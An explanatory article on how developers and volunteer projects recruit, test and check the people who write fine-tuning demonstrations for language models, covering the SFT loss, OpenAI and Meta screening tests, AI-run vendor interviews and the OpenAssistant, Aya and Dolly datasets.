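# Choosing and Screening the People Who Write Fine-Tuning Demonstrations for Language Models

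## What is a demonstration, and why does it matter who writes it?

A large language model starts out as a base model, a network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of one). A base model continues a request as it would any other text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling statute and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper in which OpenAI introduced its InstructGPT assistants, reports that the base model GPT-3, when asked in French for a short story about a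 frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, produced three more story assignments, none of which included a frog.

Developers close this gap partly by giving the model demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts, written for the model to copy. A demonstrator is anyone who writes demonstrations, whether a contractor, expert, employee, volunteer or researcher. The demonstrator pool is everyone whose demonstrations go into one training set. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a base model to reproduce demonstrations token by token.

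*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) includes one of the demonstrations behind Meta's assistant Llama 2-Chat. The prompt asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each. The demonstrator's answer opens "Hydrogen comes first as element number one" and continues in rhyming couplets, with balloons for helium, batteries for lithium and emeralds for beryllium. The prompt left nearly all of this to the writer, who chose to rhyme and to put an exclamation mark after the balloons. The writer also produced a confusing line for oxygen, "More than eight (or Oxygen) in atmospheric make", which apparently means that air holds more nitrogen than oxygen. SFT trains the model on that line exactly as it does on the better ones. In a second Llama 2 demonstration, the writer refuses a request for a brutal, profane roast and adds that intentionally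 hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable. Another demonstrator, under other instructions, might have written the roast.

People also contribute to training by making preference comparisons, in which they judge which of two or more model answers is better. Developers use these judgements in a later stage of training. Papers often call both writing demonstrations and comparing answers "annotation", so readers can easily mistake a finding about raters for one about writers.

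### What the training minimises

In SFT the developer joins each prompt and its answer into one sequence of tokens, then adjusts the model to lower a single number, the loss. In the notation of *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematics training in Bangla, lightly adapted, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_n|} m_{n,t}\,\log p_\theta\left(s_{n,t}\mid s_{n,<t}\right)$$

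Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and N for the number of demonstrations. The sequence s_n is the nth prompt followed by its answer, |s_n| is its length in tokens, s_{n,t} is the token at position t, and s_{n,<t} is everything before that position. The model gives the next token probability p_θ(s_{n,t} | s_{n,<t}). The mask m_{n,t} equals 1 for answer tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. An answer token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the inner sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model hardest where it gave the demonstrator's wording the lowest probability.

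Because of the mask, the model does not practise writing prompts. Touvron and colleagues likewise set the loss on the user's tokens to zero and updated the model only on answer tokens. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model of that name, describes another use of masking. The developers keep the incorrect parts of a worked task in the sequence but mask them out, so that the model can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. This works only for mistakes that a person or program has already found.

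*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) rewrites the loss as a comparison between the model's probabilities and a target that assigns 1 to the observed token and 0 to every other token in the vocabulary. In any single example, a good synonym therefore has the same target as gibberish. The loss also has no term that measures whether an answer is true or well written, so any quality in the training set comes from the demonstrators and the people who check their work.

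### From one writer to many

An open-ended prompt has many acceptable answers, and different people write different ones. The SFT loss reaches its minimum, as *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) notes, when the model's distribution over answers matches the distribution of the training answers. If several people wrote those answers, the distribution to match is a weighted mixture of theirs:

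$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,p_i(y\mid x)$$

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is a whole answer, p_i(y | x) is the probability that writer i would give answer y to prompt x, and w_i(x) is that writer's share of the examples for prompts like x. The shares add up to 1.

Over a very large training set, the average loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the mixture, which measures how varied the writers' answers are and doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture and the model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the mixture. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, derived this result for writers who contribute equal shares, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. The same result holds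 for unequal shares if each writer is weighted by their share.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one writer supplies 20% of the examples and opens 90% of answers with a compliment on the question, while the others do so 5% of the time. The target rate is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22

or 22%. Without that writer it would be 5%. Nobody in the pool pays compliments at a rate of 22%, so the assistant ends up with a habit that belongs to no one. Other habits come along with it. Of every 22 complimentary openings in the training set, 18 come from the one enthusiastic writer, and the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. An answer that happens to begin with a compliment will therefore tend to continue in that writer's manner.

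The dependence of w_i on x also matters in practice, because managers rarely assign prompts at random. If the same writer took 60% of the coding prompts, the target rate on coding questions would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%, even if that writer's share of the whole set were still 20%. You couldn't see this by counting each writer's examples across the whole set.

Touvron and colleagues describe seeing something close to the mixture in practice. They observe that even proficient annotators vary a good deal in how they write, and that a model trained on their work learns the variation, "including, unfortunately, the tail-end of poorly executed annotation". They also found that model performance could differ markedly between annotation platforms and vendors (companies that recruit and manage demonstrators for a developer). These observations come from one developer's project, but they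 are consistent with the formula.

### Where the assistant departs from the mixture

No real training run reaches the endpoint in the formula. Each run starts from a base model, and on prompts unlike any in the training set, the demonstrations can only redirect what that model already does. OpenAI's 2022 dataset was over 96% English and contained very little about code, but InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could also do these things with more careful prompting, so the ability must have come largely from the base model, and fine-tuning made it easier to elicit.

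Datasets are also small. OpenAI's SFT set held about 13,000 training prompts. Touvron and colleagues stopped at 27,540 demonstrations after getting better results from a small set of high-quality examples than from millions of third-party ones. They compared this finding to that of LIMA, a 2023 experiment with a small curated set. If a prompt comes with a single answer, the model is trained on only one sample of the answers the pool of writers would have given, and has to infer the rest from answers to similar prompts. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly criticizes the loss for raising the likelihood of the observed answers while disregarding other plausible ones.

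Repeated passes over a small set of demonstrations take the model further from the ideal. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's SFT models began to overfit after one pass, meaning they got worse at predicting demonstrations held out of training. OpenAI trained for 16 passes anyway, because more training still improved human ratings of the answers.

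Someone then has to decide how the finished model draws its tokens, usually by setting a temperature. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from its learned probabilities, and lower settings shift weight towards whatever was already likely. Because the model chooses among tokens, a lower temperature can make compliments either rarer or more common. If there were only two possible first tokens, one that began a compliment and one that didn't, a temperature of 0.5 would cut the 22% to about 7% (0.22² divided by 0.22² + 0.78²), and a temperature near 0 would eliminate compliments. But if every compliment starts with "Great" while the other 78% of answers are spread over dozens of first words, "Great" may well be the most likely single token, and a temperature near 0 would then start every answer with it.

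Zhang and colleagues studied how this sharpening can help. They proved that a model which reproduces an equal mixture of experts cannot outscore the best of them at a temperature of 1. At a low temperature it sometimes can, because it then acts like a majority vote, outvoting mistakes that only one expert makes. They tested this by training small models on human chess games. Models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data.

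The chess result qualifies a claim by Touvron and colleagues that the most skilled annotators' writing ability caps what an SFT model can do. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a chess position, a request for a poem has no best answer. Sampling at low temperature can remove scattered mistakes, but it won't remove a habit that most of the annotators share, and may strengthen it.

### The three-stage recipe and what followed

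The largest departure from the mixture comes from the training after SFT. The recipe that OpenAI set out in 2022 has three stages:

1. **Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, wrote the demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. **Comparisons.** Contractors ranked model answers to about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score.
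3. **Reinforcement learning.** The SFT model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

For a pair of answers, the reward model's loss is −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where r is the score, y_c the answer the rater chose, y_r the one the rater rejected, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Lambert explains that SFT updates the model per token towards a particular response, while training on preferences works on whole responses and also carries information about what to avoid. Raters could push the 22% close to zero if they dislike compliments, or well above the rate in anything the demonstrators wrote if they enjoy them. Touvron and colleagues saw the worst answers disappear over successive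 rounds of this training.

The demonstrators still influence the later stages. Most of OpenAI's comparison data came from its SFT models, so raters were mostly choosing among answers from models that had learned from the demonstrators. In the third stage, OpenAI also penalized the model at each token for drifting from the SFT model's probabilities.

OpenAI's own evaluation gives some idea of what each stage contributed. Raters ranked GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a well-crafted prompt, the SFT model, and then the models from the third stage. The SFT model also beat versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on roughly a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two compilations of public language tasks. That comparison may somewhat favour the demonstrations, because some of them answered prompts from OpenAI's customers, who also supplied the test prompts. The contractors wrote other prompts themselves.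 OpenAI's explanation concerns the tasks as much as the writers: customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, while the public datasets leaned towards classification and other tasks that a program can grade.

In 2026 SFT is still the usual opening stage, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe for reasoning models. Much of the reward now comes from automatic checks on mathematics and code. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses this recipe to train a separate specialist for each domain, then merges more than ten of them into one model. It scores hard-to-verify answers with a model that needs only a minimal set of human annotations. GLM-5's developers run three successive stages of reinforcement learning and add answers written by human experts in the last, because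 training on model-written text alone tended to make the prose verbose and formulaic.

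## How are paid contractors screened?

OpenAI in 2022 and Meta in 2023 published the fullest accounts of how developers screen the contractors they hire to write demonstrations. Both companies tested how well candidates wrote and how often they agreed with the researchers.

### OpenAI's four criteria

OpenAI found its team of about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a vendor. The same people wrote demonstrations, compared model answers and carried out the main evaluations, so a single screening process had to pick out both writers and judges. Some of the prompts would touch on controversial subjects. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI therefore wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers. It assessed candidates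 in four ways:

1. The researchers put together prompts and answers, some of them sensitive, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings (toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political text, for example). They labelled the set themselves and measured how often each candidate flagged the same items.
2. Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
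3. Candidates wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced reply. The researchers scored each one from 1 to 7 and took the average.
4. Candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about. OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so it used these answers to assemble a team that could cover a broad range between them.

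OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. The researchers worked from anonymised results, but the fourth criterion has no right answer, and they describe their final choice as subjective.

A candidate who met the 75% cutoff may have matched the researchers' rankings about as well as another researcher would have. In an earlier summarization project, which the InstructGPT paper cites for comparison, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. The comparison is rough because summarizing and responding to open-ended requests are different tasks.

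The third criterion is the only one that involves writing, and it used sensitive prompts, which were rare in the team's later work. According to OpenAI's annotations, 0.9% of the SFT training prompts contained sensitive content. Most of the demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for prompts the contractors had written themselves and 39 for customers' prompts. The contractors' median was probably lower because many of their prompts came with brief pairs of queries and responses, such as a tweet and the label "Positive". The writing test may well have found people OpenAI could trust with its most sensitive prompts, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would brainstorm or write fiction.

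### Meta's four tests

Touvron and colleagues gave candidates for Llama 2 four tests, with much more writing in them:

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Three timed parts covering grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on part one to continue, then an average of 4 on parts two and three |
| Second | 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two answers to write | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
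| Third | 31 questions, which involved grading answers and ranking different answers to the same prompt | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 questions |
| Fourth | Written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

Meta's staff marked the written answers in the second and fourth tests by hand. In the fourth, they judged "production readiness", presumably whether an answer could go straight into the training set. Candidates chose their own prompts, so they could avoid subjects they handled badly. The test therefore measured something closer to their best work than their average, and their answers might be worse than their scores suggested if a manager later assigned the prompts.

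The two companies also wanted their contractors to agree with different priorities. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI told the people producing its training data to put helpfulness to the user first. Meta told its writers to put harmlessness above being informative or helpful whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. The refusal to write a brutal roast, quoted in the previous section, follows Meta's rule. A candidate with firm, consistent views about such requests could have done well on one company's test and badly on the other's with writing of the same quality.

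### How much a pass tells the developer

A test with 31 questions leaves a good deal to luck. Suppose that a candidate has the same probability p of agreeing with Meta's team on each question of the third test, and that the questions are independent. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution. A pass requires at least 27 matches, so

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=27}^{31}\binom{31}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{31-k}$$

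where k is the number of matches and the binomial coefficient counts the ways of getting exactly k of them.

| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 2% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 98% |

Candidates who agree 70% of the time nearly always fail the test. But almost a quarter of those who agree 80% of the time pass, and about a fifth of those who agree 90% of the time fail. Real questions vary in difficulty, which would make the results slightly less random than these figures suggest.

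The reliability of a pass also depends on who applies. If 300 of 400 candidates have a true agreement rate of 80% and the other 100 have a true rate of 90%, about 69 of the 300 and about 81 of the 100 would pass. Nearly half of those who passed would then have a true rate below the pass mark of 87%.

Developers can reduce the role of luck by asking more questions. With 124 questions and a pass mark of 108, the same proportion, the 80% candidate would pass about 3% of the time and the 90% candidate about 89%. Meta instead gave several different tests, which mainly guards against letting in the wrong people. If luck on one test didn't affect the others, a candidate with an 81% chance of passing each of four tests would pass them all 43% of the time, and one with a 23% chance on each would do so about 3 times in 1,000. Losing some good candidates this way is sensible if good applicants are plentiful,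 because the developer can test more of them, whereas a poor writer who gets in may produce hundreds of demonstrations.

Meta probably chose test questions with clearer answers than the typical comparison, unless it turned away nearly everyone. If candidates gave the expected answer 73% of the time, the rate at which researchers agreed with each other in the summarization project, only about 5% would pass. If the questions were clearer, the test was good at identifying people who had misunderstood the guidelines but showed little about how candidates would handle a close call.

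### What the tests select for

The written parts of these tests select for writing skill. The timed grammar section and the long series of questions favour people who read carefully and don't give up. Most of the other steps in both companies' procedures select for agreement with the researchers.

Testing agreement seems reasonable even when the job is writing. Demonstrators usually work alone, with a prompt that leaves most decisions to them, and someone who can't tell which of two answers the developer would prefer is unlikely to write the preferred one. But passing such a test doesn't show that someone can write good answers, just as many people who can recognise a good poem can't write one. That is presumably why both companies also asked for writing samples.

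Screening removes some writers' distributions from the mixture described in the previous section and gives their shares to the writers who remain. It makes those writers more alike only in the respects that the test covers. The writer who opened 90% of answers with a compliment could have passed every test described here, unless a question happened to be about compliments or a marker found them irritating. If the researchers' own judgement is narrow, testing for agreement with it removes the people most likely to correct it.

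Filtering may work less well than teaching. *Cicero* (2018), a study of crowdsourced labelling in which workers argued about their answers, reports that filtering people by their scores on questions with known answers was ineffective because it didn't teach them the rules of a complicated task. The researchers replaced the filter with training and a test. Workers read about a concept, answered a question on it, received immediate feedback, and then took a quiz that they could retry a limited number of times. These workers labelled text rather than writing answers for a model, but the point probably applies to demonstrators too, since they also have long guidelines to learn. However, retries make it easier to pass by luck. On a test like Meta's third, a candidate who truly agrees 80% of the time would have a 41% chance of passing at least once in two attempts with fresh questions, assuming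 they learned nothing in between.

### Did OpenAI's screening make a difference?

OpenAI's paper contains a partial check on screening. The company hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors without a screening test and used none of their work for training. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3% (±1.3) of the time, compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the screened labelers who produced the training data. The difference is too large to attribute to sampling error.

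The figures show that people can judge answers consistently without passing a screening test, but not that screening made the labelers worse. OpenAI selected people who agreed with the researchers and who between them covered a range of topics and cultural groups, which might well lower their agreement with each other. A group can also agree for bad reasons, such as a shared liking for long answers. The two groups also did different work. The screened labelers worked throughout a project whose instructions kept changing, while the others only evaluated models.

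*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the labelers who had supplied the training data. This is some evidence against the worry that the model had merely learned the tastes of 40 people. But the gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3 was so wide that almost any competent reader would have noticed it, so the result is weak evidence that the two groups would agree on harder cases.

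In a second experiment, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports, OpenAI divided its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, holding out a different group each time. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had been trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The 2.8-point drop shows how well one set of people's preferences predicts another's, but doesn't measure what the screening test added. Although the paper uses "held-out" for both experiments, it describes these five groups only as a division of "our labelers", not as screened and unscreened people.

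All of this evidence concerns judging. The unscreened group wrote no training demonstrations, so OpenAI could not compare an assistant trained on their writing with one trained on the screened group's. That comparison would directly test whether screening demonstrators is worth the trouble, and it would be fairly cheap because the SFT dataset was small.

### Anthropic's looser approach

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic used crowdworkers to compare model replies, not to write demonstrations. Workers chatted with a model. At each turn it offered two replies, and the worker picked the more helpful one, or the more harmful one when the task was to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic did not filter workers on agreement or any other direct measure of the quality of their choices.

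Anthropic screened contractors mainly by their writing. It invited workers in the United States from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "master" qualification. It then assessed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and put those who did well on a select list for the rest of the project. It vetted workers from Upwork just as lightly and banned a few whose work was very poor. Anthropic reasoned that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge answers better, and that their writing was easier to check than their judgment. It also hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as worthwhile as a smaller one checked more thoroughly.

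The researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time on average, which they called poor. Choosing at random between two replies would give 50%. OpenAI's 72.6% isn't directly comparable, because it measures agreement among labelers rather than with researchers, but Anthropic noted that similar projects had done better. Screening the crowdworkers' writing also didn't make them check facts, and they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

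There is some evidence that writing skill and judgement are correlated. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes an experiment in which human judges decided which answer to a question was correct. The judges trained for a week on 24 questions, and the researchers then spent a week filtering them. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with other judges and everyone whose written explanations they had rated "low". The two measures ranked workers in much the same order. However, the judges were only explaining their decisions, which is a much narrower writing task than producing a demonstration.

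Anthropic could also tolerate more noise than a developer collecting demonstrations can. If workers pick the better of two answers 63% of the time, a reward model can still learn which answer most people prefer, given enough comparisons, because the errors partly cancel. Errors don't cancel this way in SFT. If 37% of the demonstrations are poor, SFT pushes the model towards writing poor answers at the same rate. So a project with light vetting that produced a useful assistant from comparisons is only weak support for vetting demonstrators lightly.

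### Interviews conducted by AI

By 2026, several vendors used software for the first stage of selection. Bianet, a news site based in Turkey, reports that candidates usually enter platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 through a video assessment run by an AI avatar. The avatar assesses the technical depth of a candidate's answers, counts fillers such as "um" and "like", and measures words per minute. According to Bianet, the vendors also intend it to use cadence, enunciation and pacing to judge how logically a candidate thinks.

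According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, Mercor's applicants begin with a video interview conducted by AI. The company says it also requires a small percentage of them to share their screens and show their work. One applicant, a video editor in Houston, answered an advertisement in her field and spoke to an unseen interviewer without being sure what the job would involve. The job was to describe video clips and rate generated ones. Much of the work in the story is similar or involves critiquing a model's output, so these interviews select raters and reviewers at least as often as demonstrators.

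Software can conduct spoken interviews with any number of applicants at any hour, and a live conversation is harder to hand to a chatbot than a take-home writing test. But demonstrations are written, so scoring speech could reject good writers who are nervous or speaking their second or third language, while admitting fluent talkers who write badly. To find out whether this happens, a vendor would need to compare interview scores with later ratings of the same people's written work.

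Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet, but that rate doesn't measure how well it screens them. An acceptance rate depends on the number of places and the number of applicants, so a lottery for the same places would have the same rate. Mint reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. If the claimed rate applied that year, at least 1.5 million people must have applied. Bianet quotes Reddit replies from applicants with doctorates and from experienced AI workers who had failed to get a contract and could see no pattern in who succeeded. Rejected applicants aren't neutral, but an unreliable test would produce complaints like these.

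The interviews also create records that can leak, and such a leak can harm workers much more than a leaked grammar test would. In April 2026, workers brought several class-action lawsuits against Mercor after a security breach at a third party. Bianet reports that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers.

### What developers now disclose

OpenAI and Meta chose to publish the details of their tests, but developers have since said much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators. The families were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The latest document was from August 2025 and covered GPT-5. Most of the questions concern preference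 comparisons, so the survey covers demonstrators only where the documents discuss them together with preference annotators.

Chalkidis found nothing further on selection in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models, or in Meta's documents for models after Llama 2. Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions human-generated data "from our vendors" without describing the people who produced it. Google's report on the first Gemini models says that Google considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for certain data projects, but has no information on screening. The documents for Gemma and Qwen contain nothing on how contractors were selected or screened.

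Anthropic said of Claude 3, and in similar words of Claude 4, that it works with several data work platforms "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". The tasks Chalkidis quotes from the statement are choosing between outputs, evaluating them and attacking the model to find weaknesses. This does not show whether anyone wrote demonstrations, or whether Anthropic or the platforms decided who was good enough.

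Chalkidis considers commercial secrecy as an explanation but gives more weight to three others. Developers have turned their attention to reasoning and to new capabilities such as images and tool use, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and they now rely heavily on text and judgements produced by models. This reliance on models must explain part of the change, since Meta was saying by 2024 that most of its training data at this stage came from models, but it can't explain all of it when a single vendor hires 30,000 people in a year. Those people still had to pass some kind of test, and because developers have stopped describing theirs, most of what outsiders know about the testing comes from journalists and applicants.

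## What happens when volunteers and employees write the demonstrations?

In 2023 and 2024, three projects published large sets of demonstrations written by people who had not passed a test like OpenAI's or Meta's. The organisers mostly checked the writing after people submitted it, and left much of that checking to other contributors.

OpenAssistant was an open-source attempt to build an assistant like ChatGPT, and anyone could contribute through its website. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers took part. Aya, led by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, collected demonstrations in languages poorly represented in most training sets. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries.

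Databricks, a data and software company, had its own employees write demonstrations. Its first assistant, Dolly, was trained on answers written by ChatGPT, which OpenAI's terms forbid anyone to use to train a competing model. Customers wanted a version they could use commercially, so the company needed answers written by people. *Free Dolly* (2023), the announcement of Dolly 2.0, explains that Databricks based its target on the roughly 13,000 demonstrations used to train InstructGPT and hoped that 5,000 employees could do better than OpenAI's 40 contractors.

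| | OpenAssistant | Aya | Dolly 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could write | Anyone | Anyone fluent in a supported language | Databricks employees |
| Answers in the dataset | 69,614 | 204,114 | About 15,000 |
| Languages | 35 | 65 | English |
| Reward | Points and leaderboards | Points and leaderboards | A nightly leaderboard, and an award for the top 20 |

People usually quote a larger figure for OpenAssistant, 161,443 messages, but that includes the users' side of each conversation and 8,576 messages that no person wrote.

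### Splitting the work into small tasks

A volunteer may leave after ten minutes, so OpenAssistant collected conversations one message at a time. The site offered each visitor a single task, such as writing an opening prompt, replying as the assistant or the user, labeling a message, or ranking several replies. Different people could write the question, the answer and the follow-up in the same conversation.

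The messages formed a tree. An opening prompt was the root, each reply branched off the message it answered, and any path down from the root read as a conversation. Each tree passed through a series of states:

1. **Initial prompt review.** Several users labelled the opening prompt (three, under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list). If they judged it to be spam or unsuitable, the site aborted the tree as low-grade, before anyone had spent time answering.
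2. **Growing.** The site handed out tasks for replies, labels and rankings. Under the same settings it aimed for nine messages per tree, with at most two replies to any message.
3. **End.** The tree had all its messages and took no more.

Moderators could halt a tree manually. The site also halted a tree automatically when more than 25 users had skipped the task of replying to a message, on the assumption that something was wrong with it. When a moderator deleted a message, the site also deleted every reply below it, including those that were fine on their own.

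Volunteers wrote far more questions than they could answer. Of 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 (78%) were a single prompt waiting to be chosen by lottery, and only 10,968 were complete. Many users called replying as the assistant the most enjoyable task, but it took more effort and often some research.

In Aya, some contributors wrote a prompt and an answer, others edited them, and others then rated the edited version. The editing stage was closer to training than to screening, because it taught newcomers what a demonstration looks like. Singh and colleagues had loaded the site with about a million machine-translated examples from existing datasets, which people could improve before they wrote anything of their own.

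The published dataset contains 138,844 original examples and 65,270 edited ones, of which 43,641 are edits of other Aya examples. Singh and colleagues left out any edit that changed fewer than five characters. They kept all the originals, so where an editor repaired a bad answer, the training set contains both versions. A developer who wants only the repaired version has to find these pairs and drop the original from each.

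Databricks let employees answer questions their colleagues had written, but had them judge their own competence for each one. Search Engine Journal, quoting the dataset's documentation, reports that they had to rephrase the question and choose only those they could reasonably be expected to answer correctly. Unlike an entry test, which measures a writer's average ability, this rule could keep a good writer away from a subject they know nothing about. But it depends on people recognizing what they don't know, and a contest gives them a reason to overestimate their knowledge.

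### Points and peer ratings

OpenAssistant awarded more points for an assistant reply than for a prompt, and held many of them back until other users had reacted. A reply could earn many extra points if others ranked it highly, or lose points if they marked it as spam or voted it down. The site displayed daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards.

Moderators had their own leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. There were few moderators and thousands of users, so it made sense to start with those ranked highest. Moderators could then delete a single message or everything a user had written.

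Three users reviewed each reply, and the site's threshold for accepting it was 0.6. If that figure is the share of reviewers who approved, a reply needed two votes out of three. Suppose that each reviewer independently overlooks a given mistake with probability e. The mistake then gets through with probability

$$P(\text{accepted}) = e^3 + 3e^2(1-e)$$

A mistake that 10% of reviewers would overlook gets through about 3% of the time, far less often than with a single reviewer. One that 60% would overlook gets through 65% of the time, slightly more often than with a single reviewer. So this kind of peer review is good at catching spam, rudeness and obvious nonsense, but it often misses plausible falsehoods about subjects few volunteers know. The guidelines told reviewers to research the facts and skip any reply they couldn't assess, which would help if reviewers followed them.

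To combine several people's rankings, Kilcher and colleagues used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method devised by Nicolaus Tideman. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people preferred each one, then accepts these pairwise results one at a time, starting with the strongest. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third person ranks them B, A, C, all three prefer A and B to C, and two prefer A to B, so the final order is A, B, C. If the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method skips the result that would complete it.

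Contributors to Aya earned two points for writing an original example and three for rating an existing one and editing both its prompt and its answer. Someone who cared mainly about the leaderboard would therefore have done better to change a few words in other people's examples than to write new ones. Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced the Aya Score, which averaged the ratings that a contributor's examples had received from others working in the same language. Contributors submitted more after that, and their answers became markedly longer. There was no comparison group, so the score may not have caused all of the change.

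Both volunteer projects rewarded length, though OpenAssistant did so inconsistently. In its guidelines, OpenAssistant asked for concise replies and told users not to rank by length, but it also put a progress bar on the reply-writing page to encourage longer messages. Aya urged people in its guidelines to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Edited answers were 25% longer on average, and 40% longer when the original came from another Aya contributor.

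Aya's raters also tended to approve more of longer examples, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and approval. Singh and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer longer prompts and answers. But length accounts for only about 7% of the variation in approval, and the project repeatedly told the raters to write at length.

### Who joined

OpenAssistant surveyed its volunteers through an announcement on Discord, a chat service, and received 270 replies, from about 2% of participants. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that this sample over-represents active users and those who happened to be on Discord at the time. Of the respondents, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. Over 95% were glad they had contributed, as one would expect of people who were still involved. The more useful findings are that only 59% agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of really high quality,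 and that 41% found the tasks repetitive.

The mix of languages depended heavily on who publicised the project. English was the most common language because OpenAssistant grew out of an English-speaking community of programmers. Spanish was second, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute this to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning, such as Carlos Santana.

The Aya project collected demographic details when people registered, so its figures don't depend on who chose to answer a survey later. About 68% of users said they were male and 28.5% female, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. At first people could sign in only with a Discord account. The organisers added Google accounts after discovering that people in some countries couldn't use Discord or rarely did. Nearly half the users (46%) worked on a mobile browser. Requiring a particular account or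 a desktop computer is partly a form of screening, since it excludes people whether or not they can write.

In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, acknowledged that his pool of nearly 5,000 employees in 40 countries was mostly men and included very few doctors or musicians. He thought this mattered less for a model that businesses would use for specific tasks. That may be true of summarizing a support ticket, but the employees also wrote poems and love letters.

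Letting anyone contribute therefore didn't produce a cross-section of the public in any of these cases. All three pools were mostly male, and at least two were young. Aya did reach people the others couldn't, since 58.8% of its contributions came from Asia and 27.4% from Africa.

### A few people write much of it

OpenAI's 40 contractors had managers who could assign them work, but volunteers can stop when they like, and most stop early. Aya's contributors were active for an average of five days during the year-long project. Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant proportion of OpenAssistant's data, and warn that the dataset probably over-represents those users' values and interests.

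Singh and colleagues report that the median language in Aya had 15 contributors and the mean was 24.75. Across 65 languages, that mean implies that at most about 1,600 people contributed to the published dataset, little more than half of those who registered. In 12 languages, five or fewer people produced every example. Zulu and Sindhi each had a single volunteer who did all the writing and editing.

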